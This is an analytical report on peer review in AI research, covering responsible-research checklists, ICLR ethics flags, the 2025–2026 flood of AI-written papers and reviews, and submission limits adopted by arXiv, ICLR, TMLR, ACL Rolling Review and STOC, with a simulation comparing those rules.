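In 2025, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published the responsible-research checklists of its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. "Dismissed" is a harsh word, because most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable", and some of them may have been right. Only 223 of the 1,809 papers in the main track appear to have "No" as the answer.

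Authors who answer "No" to a question are supposed to explain why, but in the main track 45% of the explanations were ten words or shorter, including 10% that were blank. The blank ones are the clearer failure, since a short explanation can be a good one. About one in six papers contradicted itself, for instance by saying that its authors had created no dataset or software and then that they had documented it. Authors were more careful about whether they had used an AI assistant, leaving 3% of their explanations on that question blank, compared with 17% on risks.

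In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the research itself rather than in what authors write on a checklist. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, and lets reviewers tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Total submissions also grew fast, so this increase alone does not mean that reviewers became more vigilant.

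Of the 2,498 flagged papers, authors withdrew or the conference rejected 1,857. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 and compared each with the original to see what the authors had done about the concern:

| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |
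| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or tests | 5 |

In 83% of cases, authors changed nothing or only the text. In the other 17%, they took steps such as removing people's names from data, adding safety tests or seeking approval from an ethics board. Nishi and colleagues could not always tell whether the flag had prompted these steps, and they may have missed the flags' strongest effects, since a researcher who abandoned a project over an ethical objection would have left no later version to find. Some of the flags were surely mistaken.

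The timing of review helps explain the result, because authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time reviewers see a paper. In 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out after a rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review "an editorial process". Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, and reviewers at the next conference might not raise it. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 likewise rarely flagged the same papers for ethics review.

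Nishi and colleagues propose that authors resubmitting a paper confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flags. They also suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. That would add to reviewers' work when conferences are short of reviewers.

These results count against the strongest form of diffusion, in which concern about harm has become part of ordinary research practice. They do not establish dilution, because nobody has comparable data from before the field's growth, when conferences did not ask about ethics at all. Nishi and colleagues also did not separate first-time authors from experienced ones. If newcomers are lowering the field's standards, first-time authors should turn out to ignore ethical objections more often than experienced ones do. Much of the data needed to check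 this is in ICLR's public reviews.

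## AI-written papers and limits on who may submit, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 the leading AI conferences received far more papers than their reviewers could read carefully. Some came from people who had let an AI system write the paper, and perhaps do the research, without checking the result. Conferences and arXiv responded by limiting how much each person may submit. Several of the new rules are hardest on people who have never published at a major venue and know nobody who has.

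### How many papers the conferences received

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,122 in 2021; 21,575 in 2025 | 30,709 in 2026 |
| ICML | – | over 24,000 in 2026 |
| ICLR | about 12,000 in 2025; 19,525 in 2026 | about 56,000 for 2027 |

Only some of these totals come from the organisers. ICLR (2026) counted the 19,525 itself, leaving out submissions in the wrong format. The ICML figure comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), a report on an experiment at that conference. The figure may omit papers that authors withdrew early. Arbuzov and colleagues take the NeurIPS 2026 total from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. Some accounts give about 40,000, but the exact count is the safer choice.

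ICLR 2027 received 55,972 submissions, according to a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou that Hiemstra (2026) reposted. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, put the figure at 60,000. They may have rounded up or counted abstracts. Abstracts were due by 11 September and papers by 16 September, and some authors probably registered an abstract but never submitted a paper. By either count, submissions roughly tripled in a year. Zhou notes that ICLR 2027 received more papers than all previous ICLR conferences combined.

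At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 3.9 per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. At the same rates, 55,972 submissions would need about 218,000 reviews and 52,000 reviewers.

### Cheap to write, slow to judge

Li and colleagues found that most of the growth in papers up to 2025 came from an increase in the number of authors. In a blog post about its 2027 policies, ICLR likewise says that much of the growth came before AI tools could contribute much to research. Since then, people have needed to know much less to produce something that looks like a paper.

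An AI agent can take a short instruction, write and run the code for an experiment, and describe the results in the format of a conference paper. The user may still not know whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment answers it, or whether somebody had already published the answer. Beginners used to pick up some of that judgement while learning to do each step, so a competent paper was some evidence of a competent author. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions can no longer rely on this inference when they hire people or award credit.

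Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a proper review still takes two hours and that each paper gets three, so each submission takes six hours of other researchers' time. On those assumptions, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, and three-quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected.

Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), checked whether authors understood their own submissions by inviting them to discuss ten papers headed for rejection without review. TMLR reported in September 2026 that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. All ten papers already looked weak, so the result is limited evidence about submissions in general.

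Other authors seem not to have read their papers through. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions and 10 arXiv papers with unfinished results. One describes its numbers as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with real ones. Others have blanks or "TBD" in place of results. Shah cautions that such text does not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

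The best figures on AI-written text come from a much smaller meeting, a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. For *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), the workshop's chairs, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, ran all the papers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. They say they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

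Single-author papers rose from 9% to 24% of the workshop's submissions and accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the total increase. They contained more AI-written text than average, as did papers by people who were first author on several submissions. The workshop was less likely to accept papers with more AI-written text. Over 90% of the papers it highlighted had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-written.

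Pangram classifies text by its style, so it can't distinguish a fabricated experiment from a sound one written up by an AI system. Researchers who write English as a second language may have good reason to use AI this way. The link between AI text and rejection might also reflect reviewers' dislike of the style, though the chairs' trouble with the abstracts suggests that many of these papers were hard to follow.

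### AI-written reviews

Reviewers also use AI. In late 2025 Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission. He asked for help on social media, and the company that makes Pangram took up the request, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

ICLR also used detection software to look for papers with large amounts of AI-written text. Because such software makes mistakes, the organisers said they would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. They also knew of possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper.

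ICML tested whether rules on AI use affect reviewing by randomly assigning some reviewers and papers to one of two policies, a complete ban on language models or permission to use them for limited help. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules, however. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a use that it forbade. The experiment therefore compares two policies rather than reviews with and without AI. Only 1,486 of about 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, and those who broke the rules had a reason to stay silent.

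At the interpretability workshop, Pangram classified 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. Among papers that Pangram classified as heavily AI-written, these reviews gave an average score of 3.82, compared with 3.08 for human-written reviews. For 24 such papers that had at least one review of each kind, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, but it suggests one way that AI-written papers and AI-written reviews could each lead to more of the other. More papers give reviewers more work, so they use AI for more reviews, which may let more AI-written papers through.

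Since July 2026, TMLR has openly used AI to generate one review of every submission, alongside the human reviews. The AI review covers only whether the work is sound, leaving people to judge its importance.

### arXiv tightens its rules

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). Its volunteer moderators have to look at every paper. Over twelve months arXiv introduced four rules to reduce their work.

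In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science without proof that another venue had accepted them. A review article summarises existing research, which language models do easily. arXiv told The Decoder that many of the review articles it received were little more than an "annotated bibliography". The rule did not apply to ordinary research papers.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors with university email addresses to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Before then, they could post without anyone's approval. The new requirement is harder to meet for someone who works alone and has to persuade a stranger than for a student in an active research group, who can ask a supervisor.

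In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who post AI output without checking it. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity campaigners welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high standard of proof protects innocent authors, but it also means the bans catch careless people more easily than dishonest ones, who can delete telltale comments before posting.

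Since October 2026 arXiv has allowed each author to submit at most two new papers per calendar month and to have at most three under consideration at once. Moderators previously set such limits case by case. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers, which delayed everyone else's by days or weeks.

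If Dietterich is right, a limit per person suits the problem. A limit of two papers a month allows 24 a year, about ten times the average of 2.36 per active computer science author in Li and colleagues' data. It also applies equally to newcomers and famous professors, unlike the endorsement rule.

### ICLR's two quotas

TMLR introduced annual limits per author in June 2026, and ICLR followed with two quotas for its 2027 conference. Each author may appear on at most 20 papers, and on at most one paper that has no eligible reciprocal reviewer among its authors. A reciprocal reviewer is an author who must review for the conference in return for submitting. To qualify, an author needs at least one accepted paper at any of 25 conferences and journals that ICLR lists, which cover machine learning, language processing, computer vision and robotics.

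A doctoral student with no publications can therefore submit several papers with a qualified supervisor, but only one without. A physician with fifty articles in medical journals counts as unqualified. If authors exceed a quota, ICLR rejects papers at random until everyone is within it. Suppose a newcomer submits two papers, each with a different colleague, and none of the three is qualified. ICLR will reject one of the papers, even though each colleague submitted only one.

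ICLR's chairs explained the one-paper rule with data from 2026. About 20% of submissions had no reciprocal reviewer. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, turning them down without full review. ICLR accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its reviewing committee. The chairs add that ICLR accepted many "excellent" papers from teams without a reviewer.

These figures work out to nearly 1,000 desk rejections (a quarter of 20% of 19,525 papers), but ICLR's summary of the 2026 conference lists only 779 in all. The chairs may have included papers in the wrong format, which the summary leaves out.

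The figures do allow a rough estimate of how many papers a conference would lose, among those its reviewers would otherwise accept, if it refused every team without a qualified reviewer. If a quarter of these teams' papers were desk-rejected, the rest would make up 15% of all submissions. If those were then accepted at half the usual rate, they would make up about 9% of accepted papers, assuming that few of the other teams' papers were desk-rejected.

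ICLR's rule is much milder than that, because everyone can still submit one paper. About 40% of the papers without a reciprocal reviewer had an author with more than one such paper, so the rule would have affected 8% of the 2026 submissions. If each of those authors had exactly two, it would have removed half of those papers, or 4% of all submissions. The chairs expected higher numbers for 2027.

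The 20-paper cap would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026, none of whom had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's chairs say that 20 papers is not a reasonable number for anyone, but they did not want to put junior researchers at risk when they can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. The cap also limits how many strangers' papers a qualified researcher can lend their name to, which is a way around the one-paper rule. The chairs admit that the rule encourages such "gift authorships" and ask people to report them.

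Reviewing duties do not keep pace with submissions, even within the cap. Anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, so a qualified author with 20 papers could meet the requirement with six reviews. At the 2026 rate, those 20 papers would need about 78. If none of the co-authors reviewed, the team would still satisfy every rule, and other people would have to supply the remaining 72 reviews. A newcomer with two papers, however, would lose one.

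### A simulation of the limits

Arbuzov and colleagues tested the one-paper rule in the simulation they had fitted to the two NeurIPS committee experiments. Each paper has a quality drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each review measures that quality with a random error of variance σ². Two independent groups of three reviewers should then give average scores that correlate at

r = 1 ÷ (1 + σ²/3)

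The 2014 committees' scores correlated at 0.55, which gives an error variance (σ²) of about 2.45. In the model, a single review therefore contains more error than information about the paper.

To study limits on authors, Arbuzov and colleagues gave each simulated author an ability that correlates at 0.5 with the quality of that author's papers. They simulated three conferences in succession so that some authors would earn an acceptance, which then qualified them to review. They compared ICLR's rule with two harsher ones that no conference in the study had adopted. A "strict rule" admits a paper only if at least one author has a past acceptance. Under a "self-limit", each lead author submits only the two papers they think best.

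| Rule | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's one-paper rule | 3.6% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Strict rule | 9.8% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Self-limit of two | 24.4% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's rule saves about 4% of reviewers' time. Authors who joined at the latest conference make up 29% of the pool but lead 76% of the papers the rule blocks. The rule doesn't raise the average quality of submissions, because the blocked papers are about as good as the others. Past acceptance is a weak indicator of ability in the model because the reviews that decide it are so noisy. Authors with an acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher in ability than the rest.

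That last result depends on the model's assumption that newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else, which ICLR's data contradict. Papers there from teams without a qualified reviewer fared much worse, even though reviewers could not see the authors' names. The model also leaves out people who submit AI-written papers in bulk. For both reasons, it probably understates how much a rule based on past acceptance improves the average submission.

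The estimate of time saved is easier to believe, because it depends mainly on how many papers the rule blocks. The simulated 3.6% is close to the 4% that follows from ICLR's figures if authors had two such papers each. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would offset only a small part of a near-tripling in submissions. Neither estimate counts people whom the quotas may have discouraged from submitting, but about 56,000 papers were still submitted with both quotas in force.

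### Judging papers in stages

Arbuzov and colleagues would let everyone submit and change how conferences read the papers. For every 1,000 submissions, their "staged funnel" works like this:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clear writing and basic errors of reasoning, and turns back about 200. A conference that does not want AI to reject papers can skip this step.
2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence. The authors correct it.
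3. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader, who needs no past acceptance. Readers receive sets of ten summaries and rank them from best to worst, which takes about an hour per set. Twenty people rank each paper.
4. The 300 papers with the best combined ranks get three full reviews each, and the conference accepts 245.

The ranking takes 1,600 hours and the full reviews 1,800, for a total of 3,400 hours, compared with 6,000 today. In the simulation, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% would be accepted 95.5% of the time, up from 74%. The design saves time because most papers get only a brief reading. It improves accuracy because combining twenty rough opinions can give a better estimate than combining three careful ones, if the errors are independent.

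Arbuzov and colleagues had no data on how well people judge a paper from its summary, so they assumed that placing a summary within a set is as accurate as a full review today. A six-minute reading may well be less reliable than a two-hour review. Different readers could also make the same mistake, since a bold false claim looks as good in a summary as a bold true one. The total leaves out the half-hour that authors spend correcting each summary, which would add 500 hours.

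The ALMA radio observatory offers a precedent. Astronomers who apply for telescope time there rank each other's proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings broadly agreed with those of the expert panels they replaced. But a telescope proposal is already a short description of what someone hopes to find, while a conference has to decide whether a finished result is true.

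The plan also has a drawback for beginners, because papers that fail before the last stage would get no written review. Someone with an experienced supervisor can do without a review more easily than someone who has no other way to learn what went wrong.

### What other venues are trying

CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, says it has adopted ICLR's one-paper rule for 2027 and is keeping its cap of 25 papers per author. Other conferences already had caps. In *Accept More, Reject Less*, Li, Song and Zhang (2025) criticise venues that remove excess papers in order of their identification numbers. If two researchers are each one paper over the limit, removing a paper they wrote together brings both within it, instead of removing a separate paper from each. In 11 years of ICLR data, a better choice of papers could have avoided up to 19% of such rejections.

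Language-processing conferences have gone further than ICLR. They share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. For 38% of them, the service could find no publication record for the authors. Since October, under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), the service has reviewed only as many papers as it has reviewers for. Each submission must name a qualified person who will review other papers in return and who vouches that the submission is good enough for a top conference. That person need not be an author and may support at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any spare places.

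ACL Rolling Review considered letting every newcomer submit one paper without providing a reviewer, much as ICLR does, but decided that its reviewers could not handle the load. Most people who submitted without providing a reviewer had submitted only one paper each, and those papers alone had overloaded the other reviewers. This is the most serious practical objection to ICLR's rule, because a limit of one paper per newcomer does not reduce the load from a large number of newcomers who each submit one.

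The policy does offer newcomers some help. The service has widened its definition of a qualified reviewer, and it plans to match beginners with mentors and to let people who have helped with reviews qualify. A newcomer without contacts still depends on the lottery.

For 2027, STOC limits every author, including newcomers, to five papers. It has also abolished anonymity, will publish every submission, and requires a video in which at least one author explains the paper. Everyone may use language models if they disclose it. The organisers worry about reviewing time, but also about speakers who can't answer basic questions, because people attend a conference to discuss results.

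From January 2027, TMLR will interview some authors before sending their papers for review. It plans to use greCAPTCHA, an automated test that generates questions about a paper and grades the answers. Payan, Shah and colleagues tried it with 31 researchers, asking them about papers they had and had not written. The scores had an AUC of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen author of a paper would outscore a randomly chosen non-author 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but people who have read and rehearsed an AI-written paper might score higher than people who are new to it. The trial was also supervised, which is harder to arrange for thousands of authors around the world.

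TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) also raises the standard for acceptance. TMLR has required a paper to be more interesting than a typical class project, and its editors point out that a student with an AI agent can now do far more for a class than two years ago. If a few generic prompts could produce the research, the editors will treat it as a class project. They suggest that authors go further by building a public tool, running a study with human participants or doing laboratory experiments. Each author must also explain how the paper fits into a longer-term plan, though a beginner may say it is a first project.

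The higher standard could reduce the number of thin papers without requiring checks on who wrote them. But laboratory experiments and large training runs cost money, so it may also raise again some of the barriers that free software had lowered. TMLR will also relax anonymity so that authors can submit public tools, but unknown authors lose some protection when reviewers can see their names.

Other proposals rely on reputation more directly. Arditi and colleagues suggest that conferences also publish the authors' names on rejected papers, so that people who submit poor work in bulk become known for it. ICLR has always done this, and it did not prevent the surge of 2026. Hiemstra would abolish submissions and have organisers invite speakers, which he thinks could improve the representation of women and researchers from low-income countries. That could happen if organisers made the effort,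 but unknown researchers would have no way to put themselves forward.

ICML has rules against splitting research into many papers. Related submissions by the same author must cite and discuss each other, and serious abuse can lead to the rejection of everything that author submitted. This makes it risky to submit large numbers of papers without burdening someone who submits a single honest one.

### Rejection without review

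Quotas remove too few papers to make the workload manageable, so organisers also reject more papers after a quick look. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) describes an editor who spends 10 to 15 minutes on a paper and rejects it if acceptance seems very unlikely. Three full reviews would take six hours. Reiter concedes that this hurts unusual or interdisciplinary papers more than those that make a small advance on familiar work. Such papers already struggle in a crowded field, and newcomers from other disciplines are likely to write them.

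In November 2026 researchers complained that ICLR's rejections were unfair and accused leading conferences of taking a "guillotine" to papers. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports ICLR's reply that some culling was necessary after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work. ICLR's schedule allowed six weeks between the deadline and the release of reviews, and no conference could have found careful reviewers for 56,000 papers in that time. But an author who gets a rejection without reasons can't tell whether an editor found a flaw, misread the paper or mistook its style for AI writing.

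### Reviewers' time and newcomers' chances

Limits are most justified where a few people take up a large share of reviewers' time. arXiv's monthly limit and the general caps address that problem without requiring credentials. ICLR could lower its cap of 20 considerably without hurting many people, especially if it gave research groups enough notice to choose which papers to submit.

The one-paper rule is harder to defend. It would have removed perhaps 4% to 8% of ICLR's 2026 submissions, and nearly all the burden falls on people without a qualified co-author. Li and colleagues found that most newcomers have an experienced co-author on their first paper. Those who don't are more likely to be working alone, in another discipline or at an institution with little AI research. Some of them submit junk, but the rule restricts them all for lacking contacts, regardless of the quality of their papers.

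Newcomers also lose if conferences do nothing. When reviewers are exhausted, whether a good paper by an unknown author is accepted depends even more on chance, and the author has less reputation to fall back on after a rejection. A newcomer with one paper may therefore gain from a rule that stops others from submitting five. ICLR's chairs make this argument, and it is reasonable as long as the limit improves the reviews.

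A fairer system would ask submitters to provide as much reviewing as their papers use, and would train those who are not ready to review. In a 2020 ICML experiment, newcomers who were selected and guided wrote reviews that were rated higher than those of regular reviewers, which suggests that this is possible on a small scale. ACL Rolling Review's mentoring plan is a larger attempt, but training takes months and requires experienced people's time, while submissions to ICLR tripled in one year.

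ICLR's decisions, due on 9 December 2026, could show how much good research the one-paper rule excludes. Because the conference removes excess papers at random, the papers it keeps from the same authors are a fair sample of the ones it removed. An acceptance rate close to that of other papers would mean the rule had excluded good research, while a very low rate would mean it had saved reviewers' time and excluded little of value. The comparison would be less reliable if authors dropped their weakest papers after ICLR's warning, but the organisers have promised to share data on how the policies worked.
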